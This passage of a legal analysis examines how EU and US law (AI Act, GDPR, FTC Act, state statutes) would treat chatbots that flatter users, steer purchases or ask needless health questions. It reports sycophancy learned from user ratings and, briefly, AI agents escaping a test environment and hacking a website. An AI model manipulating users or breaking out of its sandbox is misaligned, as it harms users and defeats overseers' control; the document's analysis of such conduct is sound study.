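The guidelines' discussion of biased systems under Article 5(1)(b) is also relevant to companies that discover a flaw after the fact. A system that disadvantages poorer people by accident does not automatically exploit them, but its provider should count as exploiting them if it knows that the system unlawfully discriminates against them, knows that significant harm is reasonably likely, and does not correct the problem. The manager who discovers the tilt in Reply B and keeps it because it increases sales makes a similar choice, though with much less at stake for each user.

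### Amendments and enforcement in 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July but left Article 5(1)(a) unchanged. It added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These bans have applied since 2 December (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

Under the new bans, a provider is responsible for material it did not intend its system to produce only if the material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, training or capabilities, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A company accused of manipulation could point out that legislators knew how to cover unintended results and did not add this wording to Article 5(1)(a). A regulator could reply that Article 5(1)(a) already covers effects. The new wording also narrows the new bans,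 which would otherwise cover any system that ever generated a banned image.

The standard would work fairly well for flattery. If repeated tests showed that the chatbot usually recommended investing in a hopeless business plan, the provider would have to explain its safeguards.

The ban on manipulation took effect in February 2025, two months before the GPT-4o update. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports the Commission's announcement that enforcement of the prohibitions would begin in August 2026. National authorities, the Commission's AI Office and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, share responsibility for enforcement. By early December, no authority appeared to have announced a decision against a chatbot under Article 5(1)(a).

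Two other rules that the Commission began to enforce in August may matter. One requires chatbots to tell users that they are talking to an AI, but this would not have helped the user in Reply A, who presumably knew. The other requires providers of the most advanced models to take measures against several risks, including harmful manipulation. That duty concerns the risk a model poses, so the AI Office may be able to demand better tests for sycophancy without first finding a user who lost money.

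### Reply C and the duties of the GDPR

The GDPR has no general ban on manipulation. It regulates the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. If a recruitment site offers the chatbot in Reply C, the site is normally the controller for the cover letters. The model's provider may also be a controller if it uses the conversations for its own purposes, such as training.

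Four requirements are especially relevant, and a controller can breach any of them without meaning to.

| Requirement | What it means | Application to Reply C |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | The controller must not use data in ways that people would not expect or that take advantage of them | Someone who wants a cover letter does not expect questions about medication |
| Data minimisation | The controller may collect only what its stated purpose requires | The letter does not need the information |
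| Data protection by design and by default | The controller must build suitable safeguards into the system | It could test for needless health questions, train or instruct the model not to ask them, and avoid storing the answers |
| Valid consent, where the controller relies on it | Consent must be free, specific, informed and unambiguous, and for health data also explicit | Typing an answer is not clearly an explicit agreement to its storage and use |

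If a chatbot asks a needless health question and the user ignores it, the company has learned nothing about the user's health, and the case for a breach of data minimisation is weak. But the duty to design safeguards already applies when the controller plans the processing, so an authority could criticise a chatbot that regularly asks such questions even if no user has answered.

Once the user answers, the company might say that the disclosure was voluntary. That would be a good point if the user had mentioned an illness unprompted, since no chatbot can stop people from typing whatever they like, but it is weaker when the company's own software asked. Santos, Bielova and colleagues argue in *Feedback to the European Data Protection Board’s Guidelines 3/2025* that the open text fields in Facebook's forms for reporting illegal content may lead people to disclose more than necessary, contrary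 to data minimisation. A chat window is also an open text field, and in Reply C the chatbot asks for medical details as well.

The company could instead argue that the question was relevant because an illness may explain a gap in employment. The chatbot could serve that purpose better with a narrower question, asking whether the user wants to mention a gap and leaving the reason to them. The company also should not be able to make every question relevant by describing its purpose as "personalised help", because the GDPR requires purposes to be specific and explicit.

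Health information is a special category of data, which companies may process only under one of a few exceptions. The most obvious exception here is explicit consent. Consent would be especially doubtful if the chatbot implied that it could not write the letter without an answer, since the user would have agreed because of a false belief.

The control version, with its order to "collect health details whenever you can", breaks the same rules as the original. Intent matters when the authority considers a fine, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that authorities may fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent infringement. The written order would make intent easy to prove. In the original version, the authority would probably have to show that a careful company would have noticed the chatbot's habit. The authority could still order the company to change the chatbot without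 proving intent or negligence.

### The data protection board's guidelines and conversation

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) finalised its Guidelines 3/2022, on deceptive design on social media, in February 2023. Its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025) are still a consultation version, and comments closed on 31 October 2025.

Neither set of guidelines settles whether a conversation is an interface. The 2022 guidelines concern "social media platform interfaces", although they cover the wording of information as well as its layout. The 2025 draft's passage on deceptive design uses the DSA's term "online interfaces" and does not mention conversation. Santos and colleagues pointed out in their response to the draft that dark patterns also operate beyond traditional user interfaces, but their example was a countdown timer in a website's code.

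This gap matters less for Reply C than it would under the DSA, because the GDPR's duties depend on what a controller does with personal data. A company that stores an unnecessary medical history has the same problem whether it got the history from a form, a phone call or a chatbot.

The guidelines' wording on intent differs somewhat from the DSA's. They describe deceptive patterns as ones that "attempt to influence users" into unintended or unwilling decisions about their data, and an attempt normally requires someone to make it. Recital 67 of the DSA, by contrast, covers both purpose and effect. Santos and colleagues complain that neither the DSA nor the board's guidelines define "purpose" and "effect", and propose definitions. Under these, a platform acts on purpose if it adopts a dark pattern as a strategy and knows that a certain result, such as collecting more data, is reasonably likely.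 An effect is a consequence for users that the platform neither intended nor expected. Reply C would therefore begin as an effect and become purposeful if the company discovered the habit and kept it to collect more data.

Mondaq's *The Digital Services Act and the GDPR* summarises the two-part test that the 2025 draft uses to separate the GDPR from the DSA's ban on dark patterns. The GDPR covers a deceptive pattern if it involves processing personal data and the manipulation is linked to how the company processes that data. For example, a false claim that only three items are left, with a request for an email address to reserve one, meets both parts because the false urgency serves to collect the address.

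Almost every chatbot conversation meets the first part, since the company processes the user's messages and often connects them to an account. The second part therefore decides most cases:

- Reply C meets it if the question manipulates the user, because the manipulation consists in obtaining the data.
- Reply A normally doesn't, because the chatbot would praise the plan without the user's personal details. Flattery adjusted to a stored profile is the exception.
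- Reply B doesn't either, unless personal data shaped the recommendation. The law firm GVZH likewise considers the GDPR unlikely to cover patterns that merely push people towards a purchase.

The answer also determines who investigates. Osborne Clarke notes that the DSA's exclusion for practices under the GDPR moves such cases to data protection authorities. But the test only allocates cases between the two laws. A company that passes it must still meet the GDPR's ordinary duties for any data it collects, so an authority could object to the storage of medical details in Reply C even if it found nothing manipulative in the question.

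### The fine against Replika's maker

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has taken action against Luka Inc., the American company behind Replika, an AI companion that people confide in. In February 2023 the Garante ordered Luka to suspend the service in Italy because of risks to children, as Insurance Journal (2025) reports. It later fined Luka €5 million, which Digital Policy Alert's *Italy* dates to 10 April 2025, and ordered the company to bring its data processing into line with the GDPR.

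According to datepersonale.md's *Administrative fine of 5 million euros*, Luka had not identified a legal basis for its data processing by 2 February 2023, and its privacy policy was deficient in several respects. Luka also had no age checks, although it said that minors could not use Replika, and the checks it introduced later were flawed. These grounds for the fine had little to do with what Replika said to its users.

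The articles Luka infringed still include most of the duties relevant to Reply C. The EDPB's *AI: the Italian Supervisory Authority fines company behind chatbot “Replika”* lists the provisions on lawfulness, fairness and transparency, data minimisation, and data protection by design. The Garante could apply them without proving that Luka intended to manipulate anyone or that a particular conversation had changed a user's decision.

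An authority investigating Reply C could similarly ask the recruitment site for its legal basis for storing health data, its privacy notice and its tests for unnecessary questions. Proving that documents are missing is easier than proving manipulation, but a company with all its documents in order might still have a chatbot that asks unnecessary personal questions.

The Garante also opened a separate inquiry into the AI system behind Replika, including the legal basis for processing data throughout the system's life and the training of its language model. The inquiry's declared subject is whether Luka was allowed to use the data. Examining the training could help explain why the chatbot asks unwanted questions, but a model trained entirely on lawful data can still learn to ask about a user's illnesses.

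## Deception and unfairness under Section 5 of the FTC Act

The United States has no general federal law against dark patterns or manipulative AI. The FTC relies instead on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which has prohibited "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" since 1938. This wording suits chatbots well because it covers almost any business, including the provider of a standalone chatbot, and doesn't mention interfaces. Deception and unfairness are separate tests, and the FTC can win by proving either one. Neither requires proof that the company meant to mislead or harm anyone, and the company's state of mind matters mainly when the FTC seeks money from it.

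### The deception test

The usual source for the deception test is a policy statement that the FTC (1983) sent to Congress. The agency has to show that:

1. a representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers;
2. those consumers are acting reasonably in the circumstances;
3. the point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect people's choice or use of a product.

The FTC can find a practice deceptive without proving that it misled any particular customer. It only has to show that the practice would mislead "a significant minority of reasonable consumers." If a company targets a group such as the elderly or the terminally ill, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would react. That standard would apply to a companion app marketed to lonely people, but probably not to a general chatbot that happens to have lonely users.

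Intent is not an element of deception under Section 5. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, calls it well settled that a company's motive is irrelevant to liability for deception. Sayyed once headed the FTC's policy planning office and is otherwise sceptical of the agency's plans for AI, so the agency's supporters and critics seem to agree on this point.

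Intent does make a case easier to prove. Under the 1983 statement, the FTC presumes that an interpretation of a claim is reasonable if the company intended to convey it. If the company meant to imply a claim, the FTC also infers that the claim was material. In the control version of Reply B, the order in the system prompt could help establish both points. In the original version, the FTC might need a survey to show what users took the recommendation to mean and whether it affected their choice.

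### The unfairness test and the fraudulent checks

A practice is unfair under 15 U.S.C. 45(n) if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. In its earlier policy statement on unfairness, the FTC described unjustified consumer injury as the "primary focus" of the FTC Act.

The most useful precedent for chatbots involves Qchex, a website that let people create and send checks. Users only had to enter basic bank details, a payee and an amount, so fraudsters could easily draw checks on other people's accounts. Between 2000 and 2006, Qchex froze more than 13,750 user accounts for fraud. Those accounts had produced nearly 155,000 checks worth over $402 million, more than half the value of all checks drawn through the site.

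Qchex argued that it hadn't caused the losses, because the site could not create a check without a user's input. In *FTC v. Neovi, Inc.*, Judge McKeown (2010) rejected this argument for the federal appeals court in California. By the same logic, she wrote, a publisher would not create books, because an author supplies the words. She held that the FTC did not have to prove "actual knowledge of the harm". Companies can be liable for practices that contribute to other people's schemes if the injury is a predictable consequence.

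A chatbot provider could make almost the same argument as Qchex, since a chatbot replies only when someone prompts it. The argument would be even weaker for a chatbot, because the provider's own model writes the reply, whereas fraudsters chose the amounts and payees on Qchex's checks.

Qchex, however, had received hundreds of letters and thousands of calls about unauthorised checks, and its president testified that it had expected fraudulent use from the beginning. It eventually tried to verify accounts by depositing a few cents in them and asking users for the exact amount, but this verification covered only one account per user and didn't apply to emailed checks. The court therefore didn't have to decide whether a careful company is liable when its system causes harm that nobody could have predicted. The statute has no exception for such a company, but a judge could read McKeown's emphasis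 on predictability as creating one.

McKeown also confirmed that an injury can be substantial if it does "small harm to a large number of people". An American court can therefore add up many small losses from Reply B, whereas the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act make this difficult.

### The dark-pattern cases

In September 2022 the FTC's staff published *Bringing Dark Patterns to Light*, a report that applied these tests to online design tricks such as false countdowns, hidden fees and obstacles to cancelling. The staff advised companies that test designs on customers to measure whether people understand the terms, as well as how much they buy, and to fix any design they find is creating false beliefs. That advice suits a developer testing a more flattering model equally well, although a staff report isn't binding.

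Three months later the FTC announced its settlement with Epic Games over purchases in Fortnite. According to the FTC, the game's inconsistent button layout led players to buy items by accident, such as when waking the game from sleep mode or previewing a costume. Epic also locked the accounts of players who disputed charges with their card issuers. The FTC based the $245 million for refunds on unfairness, because Epic had charged people without their consent. A separate $275 million penalty concerned children's privacy. The FTC said that Epic had ignored more than a million complaints about unwanted charges. In principle, the FTC could have proved unfairness without those complaints, but they made it very hard for Epic to argue that the injury was unforeseeable.

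In June 2023 the FTC brought a larger case against Amazon, accusing it of enrolling people in Prime without their consent and making cancellation needlessly difficult. Amazon's staff had named the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about a war. The FTC relied on Section 5 and the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), a 2010 law on subscriptions that renew until the customer cancels. ROSCA requires online sellers to disclose the main terms before they collect billing information, get the customer's informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

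On 17 September 2025 the judge ruled that Amazon had broken ROSCA by collecting billing details before it disclosed the terms. Amazon settled eight days later, soon after the trial began, without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion in refunds and a $1 billion civil penalty.

The FTC can seek refunds under ROSCA without proving that the company knew it was breaking the law. For a civil penalty, it has to show actual knowledge or "knowledge fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances", so the internal documents about Prime were especially useful in seeking the penalty.

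A chatbot could cause a violation of the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) that nobody intended. Suppose a shop's chatbot signs a customer up for a free trial without mentioning that it renews at $15 a month. The shop might have to refund the charges even if it did not know the chatbot was leaving out the renewal terms.

### An order to stop and a demand for money

Flattery and most biased recommendations break no specific rule, so the FTC would have to rely on Section 5 alone. It could then obtain an order against the company fairly easily, but would struggle to recover users' money.

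For decades the FTC recovered money by suing companies in federal court under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which allows a court to issue a "permanent injunction". Courts interpreted this as permission to order refunds too. Chemerinsky, Schafler and Pomerantz (2016) challenged that interpretation on behalf of Charles Gugliuzza, stressing that Section 13(b) provides for injunctions. Gugliuzza was the former president of Commerce Planet, which had offered a "free" kit for selling goods in online auctions and then charged people for a subscription that many hadn't noticed. A court had ordered him to pay $18.2 million. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

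In April 2021 the Supreme Court accepted essentially the same argument in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, a case about payday loans. The Court held unanimously that Section 13(b) does not authorise refunds or the surrender of profits. The courts in the Qchex case had ordered the company to give up $535,358 in revenue and change its practices. Today the FTC could use Section 13(b) only to seek the change in practices.

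| What the FTC wants | What it must prove about the state of mind |
|---|---|
| An order to stop an unfair or deceptive practice | Nothing |
| Refunds for breaking an FTC consumer-protection rule or ROSCA | Nothing |
| Refunds for breaking Section 5 alone, after a final FTC order | A reasonable person would have known that the practice was dishonest or fraudulent |
| A civil penalty for breaking such a rule or ROSCA | The company knew, or the circumstances imply that it knew, that the practice was unlawful |
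| A civil penalty for a practice the FTC has condemned in a litigated case against someone else | The company actually knew that the practice was unlawful |
| A civil penalty for breaking an order against the same company | Nothing |

The standard for refunds under Section 5 alone would be hard to meet for any of the three original replies, because a reasonable person would not normally consider it dishonest to train a chatbot on users' ratings. The case is much stronger against a company whose manager discovers the tilt in Reply B and keeps it because it brings in sales. Even then, the FTC has to complete an administrative case before it can sue for refunds.

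Settlements can avoid these limits because a company can offer money to end a dispute, even if the FTC might not have won that money in court. Epic, for example, agreed to its $245 million payment after *AMG*.

A court can issue an order against an executive personally if they took part in a deceptive practice or had the authority to control it. To make the executive pay, the FTC must usually also prove knowledge, reckless indifference to the truth, or deliberate avoidance of it. In a case about unauthorised charges, the Ninth Circuit (2010) upheld an order that made the payment processor InterBill and an executive named Wells liable for customers' entire losses. Wells had failed to make reasonable checks and had ignored materials that didn't match the programme he thought he was serving. An executive who is warned about a flattering model and refuses to have it tested would be taking a similar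 risk.

The order to stop also causes problems when a chatbot's replies vary. In 2018 another federal appeals court set aside an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order required "reasonable" data security without specifying what the company had to do. An order to stop "excessive flattery" could fail for the same reason unless it specified a test and a limit. The company would want a limit it could meet, because it can be fined for each breach, even an unintended one.

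### Whether a reply is the company's representation

The FTC could treat a chatbot's reply as a statement by the company. Under the deception test, companies are already responsible for what their sales staff tell customers, including spoken claims that no manager approved. A shop's chatbot does a salesperson's job, so the shop should be responsible if the chatbot falsely claims that a treadmill is ideal for bad knees. The comparison is weaker for a general chatbot, since most of its replies aren't sales claims.

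Alternatively, the FTC could challenge the company's description of its chatbot, using the replies to show that the description is false. It took that approach against DoNotPay, which advertised its chatbot as a "robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether the chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's. In an order that became final in January 2025, the company agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence. The FTC didn't need to show that anybody had programmed the chatbot to give bad legal advice.

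The DoNotPay approach suits Reply A, the praise for a business plan that cannot make money. Under the 1983 statement, selling a product implies that it is fit for its purpose. A company that sells its chatbot as a business adviser therefore implies that the chatbot can tell a hopeless plan from a promising one. If the chatbot praises both, the implied claim is false, even if the company believed it. The claim is also material, because it gives customers a reason to pay for the service.

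The company's best defence is that the praise in Reply A is an opinion. The FTC generally doesn't challenge honest opinions if consumers understand their source and limits. It does act if an opinion misrepresents its own basis, or if people reasonably take it as fact. A user who asks for an assessment of a plan will naturally assume the praise is based on one. If the chatbot would have praised almost any plan, that assumption is wrong. Under the statement, expert opinions usually count as factual claims, which helps the FTC if the company has advertised its chatbot's expertise.

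How far advertising creates such promises is disputed. Sayyed regards slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket" as puffery, meaning exaggeration that ordinary people don't take seriously. That is fair for the slogan on its own, but less convincing when the chatbot then gives detailed financial advice in a confident tone, because the FTC judges the overall impression rather than each phrase separately.

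Reply B may be easier to challenge, since it concerns a product the company sells. The FTC requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for objective claims, so a claim can be deceptive merely because the company had no evidence for it. Suppose the chatbot tells the user that the company's app makes fewer tax errors than any rival. If the model invented the comparison, the company had no basis for it, even if the claim later turns out to be true.

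If Reply B contains no such claim, the FTC would have to show that the reply looked like impartial advice. The FTC (2016) has a policy on advertisements whose format misleads people about what they are, such as ones that look like news articles. A court could apply the same reasoning to an answer that looks like a neutral comparison. The company would object that nobody ordered an advertisement, and that people expect a company's chatbot to know that company's products best. A survey of users could settle whether they do expect that.

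Reply C, which asks about illnesses and medication during work on a cover letter, makes no factual claim, but it may imply that the letter requires the information. The FTC has found deception where sales staff misrepresented why they were contacting a customer, and a misleading reason for asking about someone's health is comparable. A company whose privacy policy promises to collect only necessary information would be more exposed to a deception claim, because the questions would make that promise false.

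The FTC can also act over how a company uses the answers. In 2023 BetterHelp, an online counselling service, agreed to pay $7.8 million to settle with the FTC. It had urged visitors to fill in a questionnaire about their mental health and promised to keep the answers private, but used and shared them for advertising. The FTC objected to the use of the data and the broken promise, so the case is little help against a company that asks an unnecessary question and keeps the answer to itself.

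### What a disclaimer can cure

Most chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes. Under the 1983 statement, fine print or a routine disclaimer might not be enough to correct a misleading message. In an old case about Listerine mouthwash, the advertiser admitted that the product offered no absolute protection against colds, then promised fewer of them. The FTC held that the admission did not correct the false message that Listerine prevents colds.

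A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes doesn't warn users about flattery. A warning about flattery would have to say plainly that the chatbot tends to agree with users and appear where they ask for advice, and few companies would want to display that.

Under the statement, a company can break the law with a deceptive first contact even if the customer learns the truth before paying. If a chatbot uses an invented claim to draw someone into buying an app, an accurate description at the checkout might not protect the company.

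### The three replies as unfair practices

Unfairness avoids the difficulty of finding a false statement, but the FTC has to prove injury.

| | Substantial injury | Could the user avoid it? | Benefits on the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | The loss of €8,000 | By asking someone else, but the user has little reason to think this is necessary | Encouragement, which also helps people with good plans |
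| Reply B | Small for each user, possibly large in total | By comparing apps, which is the work the user gave the chatbot | Convenience, if the app is adequate |
| Reply C | Uncertain unless someone misuses the answer | Usually, by not answering | Sometimes a better letter |

Reply A satisfies the first condition most clearly. The user is also better protected than in Europe, where someone starting a business may not count as a consumer. The FTC treats small businesses as consumers, and McKeown counted businesses, including the bank Goldman Sachs, among Qchex's victims.

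Whether the user could have avoided the loss is a harder question. McKeown treated it as a question of free and informed choice. Nobody forced the user to invest, and an accountant could have found the flaw in ten minutes. But people can't make an informed choice about whether to trust a chatbot's praise unless they know how readily it gives praise. The company's case is stronger if its chatbot urged the user to get independent advice, and stronger still if it did so prominently.

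The outcome for Reply A may depend on how the FTC defines the practice. If the practice is offering a chatbot to the public, the benefits to millions of users easily outweigh some bad investments. If it is releasing a model without testing whether it praises hopeless plans, the only benefit is the money saved on testing. Qchex's service was useful to honest customers too, but the FTC defined the practice as creating and delivering *unverified* checks. It would be sensible to define a chatbot case just as narrowly, which would mean comparing the chatbot as released with the same chatbot with reasonable safeguards.

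The case against Reply C is weak under this test because the user can usually ignore the question. The case is stronger if the chatbot asks repeatedly or will not continue without an answer.

### From the "luring test" to the Rytr reversal

The FTC's clearest warning about manipulative chatbots is *The Luring Test*, a May 2023 staff blog post by FTC lawyer Michael Atleson. He wrote that companies might use generative AI to steer people unfairly or deceptively into harmful decisions, such as those about money, health and jobs. He also wanted chatbots to make clear when a commercial relationship is behind a recommendation. That advice fits the control version of Reply B better than the original, which involves no deal to disclose and a tilt that nobody knows about.

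*Wired* reported in March 2025 that the FTC had removed the post from its website, along with many others from the previous administration. The removal didn't change the law, because a staff post can't create or cancel a legal duty. But companies can no longer treat the post as a guide to the agency's priorities.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions, with a focus on children and teenagers. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC asked how they make money from users' engagement, generate replies, and test for harmful effects before and after release. It issued the orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which allows it to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. A similar study of social media and video services took almost four years to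 produce a staff report.

These orders could still affect a later case about replies nobody intended. If a company has told the FTC that its tests found excessive flattery, it can hardly claim that it didn't know about it. A company that reports that it ran no tests would avoid that problem but would look careless.

In another case, the FTC acted against unintended output but later reversed its position. Rytr sold an AI writing tool with a feature for generating customer reviews. According to the FTC's 2024 complaint, a user could enter a few words and receive a detailed review with claims unrelated to the input. The FTC alleged that Rytr had given its customers the means to deceive others and that offering the feature was unfair. Rytr accepted an order that banned it from selling any review-writing service.

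Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, dissented. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* that Ferguson argued unfairness requires proof of substantial injury that people cannot avoid. He thought it wrong to penalise a developer because others could misuse a general-purpose tool. Ferguson later became the agency's chair, and in December 2025 the FTC set the order aside, concluding that the original case had not met the requirements of Section 5 and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

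The reversal makes the FTC less likely to act against a provider merely because its model could produce harmful text. It protects the providers in the three replies less. In Rytr's case, any harm depended on a customer publishing a fake review. A user who loses €8,000 after Reply A has suffered a concrete injury, and no third party misused the tool. The FTC would still need evidence of actual or likely losses from real conversations.

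### The 2026 proposal on steering

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement about AI companies that steer their models' answers. Its commissioners voted 2–0 to request comments (FTC 2026). The FTC's main concern was political, as it suspected companies of distorting answers for undisclosed ideological purposes or to comply with state laws against discrimination. But the legal theory also covers commercial steering. Comments closed on 31 July, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December.

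In passages that Sayyed quotes, the FTC argues that AI companies' advertising has told the public, openly or by implication, that their chatbots try to give the best answer that technology and resources allow. Users therefore expect answers that serve their own objectives. On this reasoning, a company deceives users if it designs the system to pursue a different objective and doesn't disclose this, even if its motives are good.

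The control version of Reply B fits this theory. The user wants the best bookkeeping app, the system prompt contains an instruction to recommend the company's own, and nobody tells the user about that instruction.

The original versions are more difficult because the FTC treats hallucinations differently. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) reports that hallucinations "in and of themselves" are not the agency's concern. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), a summary by lawyers at Covington, says the distinction is between intentional steering and errors caused by technological limitations. The motive behind a deliberate design choice would then be irrelevant, so the FTC could condemn a company that steered its chatbot with good intentions, yet ignore one whose chatbot gave the same bad answer by accident.

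Flattery could be classed as either an undisclosed objective or a technological limitation. The developer of the chatbot in Reply A deliberately trained it to earn good ratings, and users may not know this, so approval could count as an undisclosed objective that competes with accuracy. The developer would answer that ratings were an imperfect measure of helpfulness and that nobody yet knows how to measure it perfectly. Before anyone discovers the flattery, the developer's argument seems at least as strong as the FTC's. That argument no longer works once the developer knows that a reward signal makes the model praise bad plans and keeps the signal because users stay longer.

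If the tilt in the original Reply B comes only from text that happened to be in the model's training data, it is closer to a hallucination. Reply C falls almost entirely outside the theory, because a question can be unnecessary without being inaccurate.

Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026) advises companies to consider whether their public statements about accuracy match the objectives their models are designed to optimise. A company that trains on thumbs-up ratings may therefore take a risk by saying "our model is trained to give you the best answer", because those ratings reward the answers users like.

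Critics object to the theory itself. In its proposal, the FTC accepts that AI systems pursue several objectives at once and that consumers often expect this. Sayyed complains that the agency gives companies no workable way to tell which objectives they must disclose. He also thinks it has too little evidence of what consumers expect. The agency cites a finding that, more than 90 per cent of the time, users accept AI answers without checking them. This shows that users rely on the answers, but it doesn't show what they believe about how the systems were trained.

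Sayyed adds that much advice, for example about a marriage, has no single accurate answer. He would limit the theory to things a court can verify, such as whether a chatbot followed a stated constraint. That limit would exclude a good deal of flattery, but not necessarily Reply A, because anyone can verify that a product cannot earn a profit if it costs more to make than customers will pay.

Other critics go further. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) argues that the FTC has misunderstood how companies build AI systems. The EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, asked the agency to withdraw the proposal, partly because the group considers the theory broader than Section 5 allows. The International Center for Law & Economics points out that the market already disciplines companies whose systems repeatedly give false or unreliable answers. Similarly, under the 1983 statement, the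 FTC is more cautious about alleging deception when a product is cheap, frequently bought and easy to evaluate. But competition is a poor remedy for flattery, because users tend to rate flattering answers highly and return for more.

Even a final policy statement would not bind the courts. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) notes that a policy statement is normally an agency's least binding form of guidance. The FTC would still have to prove deception in each case, and violating the statement would not lead to a civil penalty, whereas violating a formal rule can.

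### Ferguson's tool and the missing instruction

By the autumn of 2026, Ferguson was speaking more forcefully about AI companies' responsibility. That summer, OpenAI's agents had escaped a poorly isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. At a Reuters event on 25 September, Ferguson criticised people who describe AI agents in human terms to shield companies from liability for outcomes the companies caused. He argued that if someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody would ask what to do about the tool.

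Zweifel-Keegan also reports that the FTC has opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The investigation reportedly covers safety controls for agents, the handling of consumers' data and incidents in which agents left their test environments. Section 5 could help here because federal hacking law applies to people who "intentionally access" a computer, and the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that such laws are poorly suited to autonomous agents.

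Ferguson's tool example fits the control versions of the three replies better than the originals, where nobody told the chatbot to flatter, steer or pry. His broader point, that companies answer for the outcomes they cause, could cover both. He also said that "audit trails tell the real story". For an agent that makes purchases, a log can show who authorised the task and what limits applied. For the original Reply A, it would show a user's question and a cheerful answer, with no instruction in between. The FTC would have to look for the cause in the training records and the tests the company ran before release.

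## State consumer law, chatbot statutes and the free-speech defence

While the FTC was studying companion chatbots, state attorneys general began suing the companies that make them. Every state bans deceptive practices, and many of these laws copy the wording of Section 5 of the FTC Act. They usually let a state seek penalties for a first breach.

### Intent in state consumer law

Most of these laws don't require proof that a company meant to deceive anyone, but some require knowledge or intent for particular claims. The details vary even among Iowa, Kansas and Arkansas, which all sued OpenAI in October 2026.

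| State | What the statute requires | Effect on a reply nobody intended |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa | For an injunction or refunds, the state need not prove intent to deceive. Hiding a material fact counts only if the company intended people to rely on the omission | A false claim is enough, but a failure to disclose flattery is harder to pursue |
| Kansas | A company must make a false claim about a product "knowingly or with reason to know"; exaggeration of a material fact must be "willful" | A careless company may be liable for false claims, but probably not for exaggerated praise |
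| Arkansas | A company must make a false claim about a product "knowingly", although a general clause on deceptive practices omits that word | The state would have to rely on the general clause |

Suppose that in Reply B the chatbot falsely claims that only the provider's own bookkeeping app can handle sales tax. Iowa could seek an order against the provider whatever anyone there knew. In Kansas, the provider's failure to run an obvious test might show that it had reason to know the claim was false. Arkansas would have a much easier case in the control version, where someone instructed the chatbot to recommend the app, especially if that person knew the claim was false.

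### California's definition and the weight of intent

California's privacy law defines a dark pattern mainly by an interface's "substantial effect" on people's choices, and intent plays only a small part. The California Privacy Protection Agency told businesses in its 2024 advisory, *Avoiding Dark Patterns*, that dark patterns "are about effect, not intent".

Under the regulations of the California Privacy Protection Agency (2026), in force since 1 January, intent is "not determinative" of whether an interface is a dark pattern, but is "a factor to be considered". If a company did not intend an interface to impair people's choices, but knows that it does and leaves it unchanged, the interface "is still a dark pattern".

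A company that knew nothing could argue that this last rule would be unnecessary if ignorance were never a defence. The regulator can answer that the same provision first defines a dark pattern by its effect, without any condition about knowledge. The regulator's reading seems better, though the company's ignorance could still count in its favour as evidence about its intent.

An earlier version, reproduced in Prighter's *Requirements for Methods for Submitting CCPA Requests and Obtaining Consumer Consent*, was more lenient towards companies that knew about a problem, because their interface only "may still be a dark pattern". But it also let deliberate ignorance count against a company, which the current provision no longer mentions. A manager who discovers the tilt in Reply B and keeps it is therefore worse off under the current wording, while one who avoids looking for it may be slightly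 better off.

The definition matters mainly for consent, because an agreement obtained through a dark pattern does not count as consent. The regulations govern how businesses handle privacy requests and ask permission to use personal data, so they would do little about Replies A and B, which don't ask for such permission.

Reply C, in which the chatbot asks about illnesses while helping with a cover letter, could lead to a request that the rules do cover. Suppose the chatbot then asks whether the recruitment site may sell the user's medical details, and accepts only "yes" or "ask me later". The regulations give that pair of options as an example of an unfair choice. They also prohibit misleading statements in requests for consent, so the site would struggle to argue that the regulations apply to buttons but not to a chatbot's sentences.

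### The attorneys general's letter on sycophancy

The letter that 42 Attorneys General (2025) sent to 13 AI companies on 9 December addresses unintended manipulative replies more directly than any American statute. It calls "sycophantic and delusional outputs" dark patterns. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Character Technologies, which makes the companion chatbot Character.AI. The signatories came from both parties and included officials from Washington, D.C. and three territories, but California and Texas did not sign. Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) names Pennsylvania, New Jersey, West Virginia and Massachusetts as the leaders.

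The attorneys general wrote that giving human feedback too much influence during training, for example by rewarding thumbs-up ratings, can make a model more sycophantic "in ways unintended by the developer". Their evidence included OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update. But they warned that companies could be liable for failing to prevent sycophantic replies before release or to correct them afterwards.

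They suggested several legal grounds for this. State laws require companies to warn users of risks, avoid selling defective products or using unfair or deceptive practices, and protect children's privacy online. Some replies might also break criminal laws, such as those against encouraging suicide or giving mental health advice without a licence.

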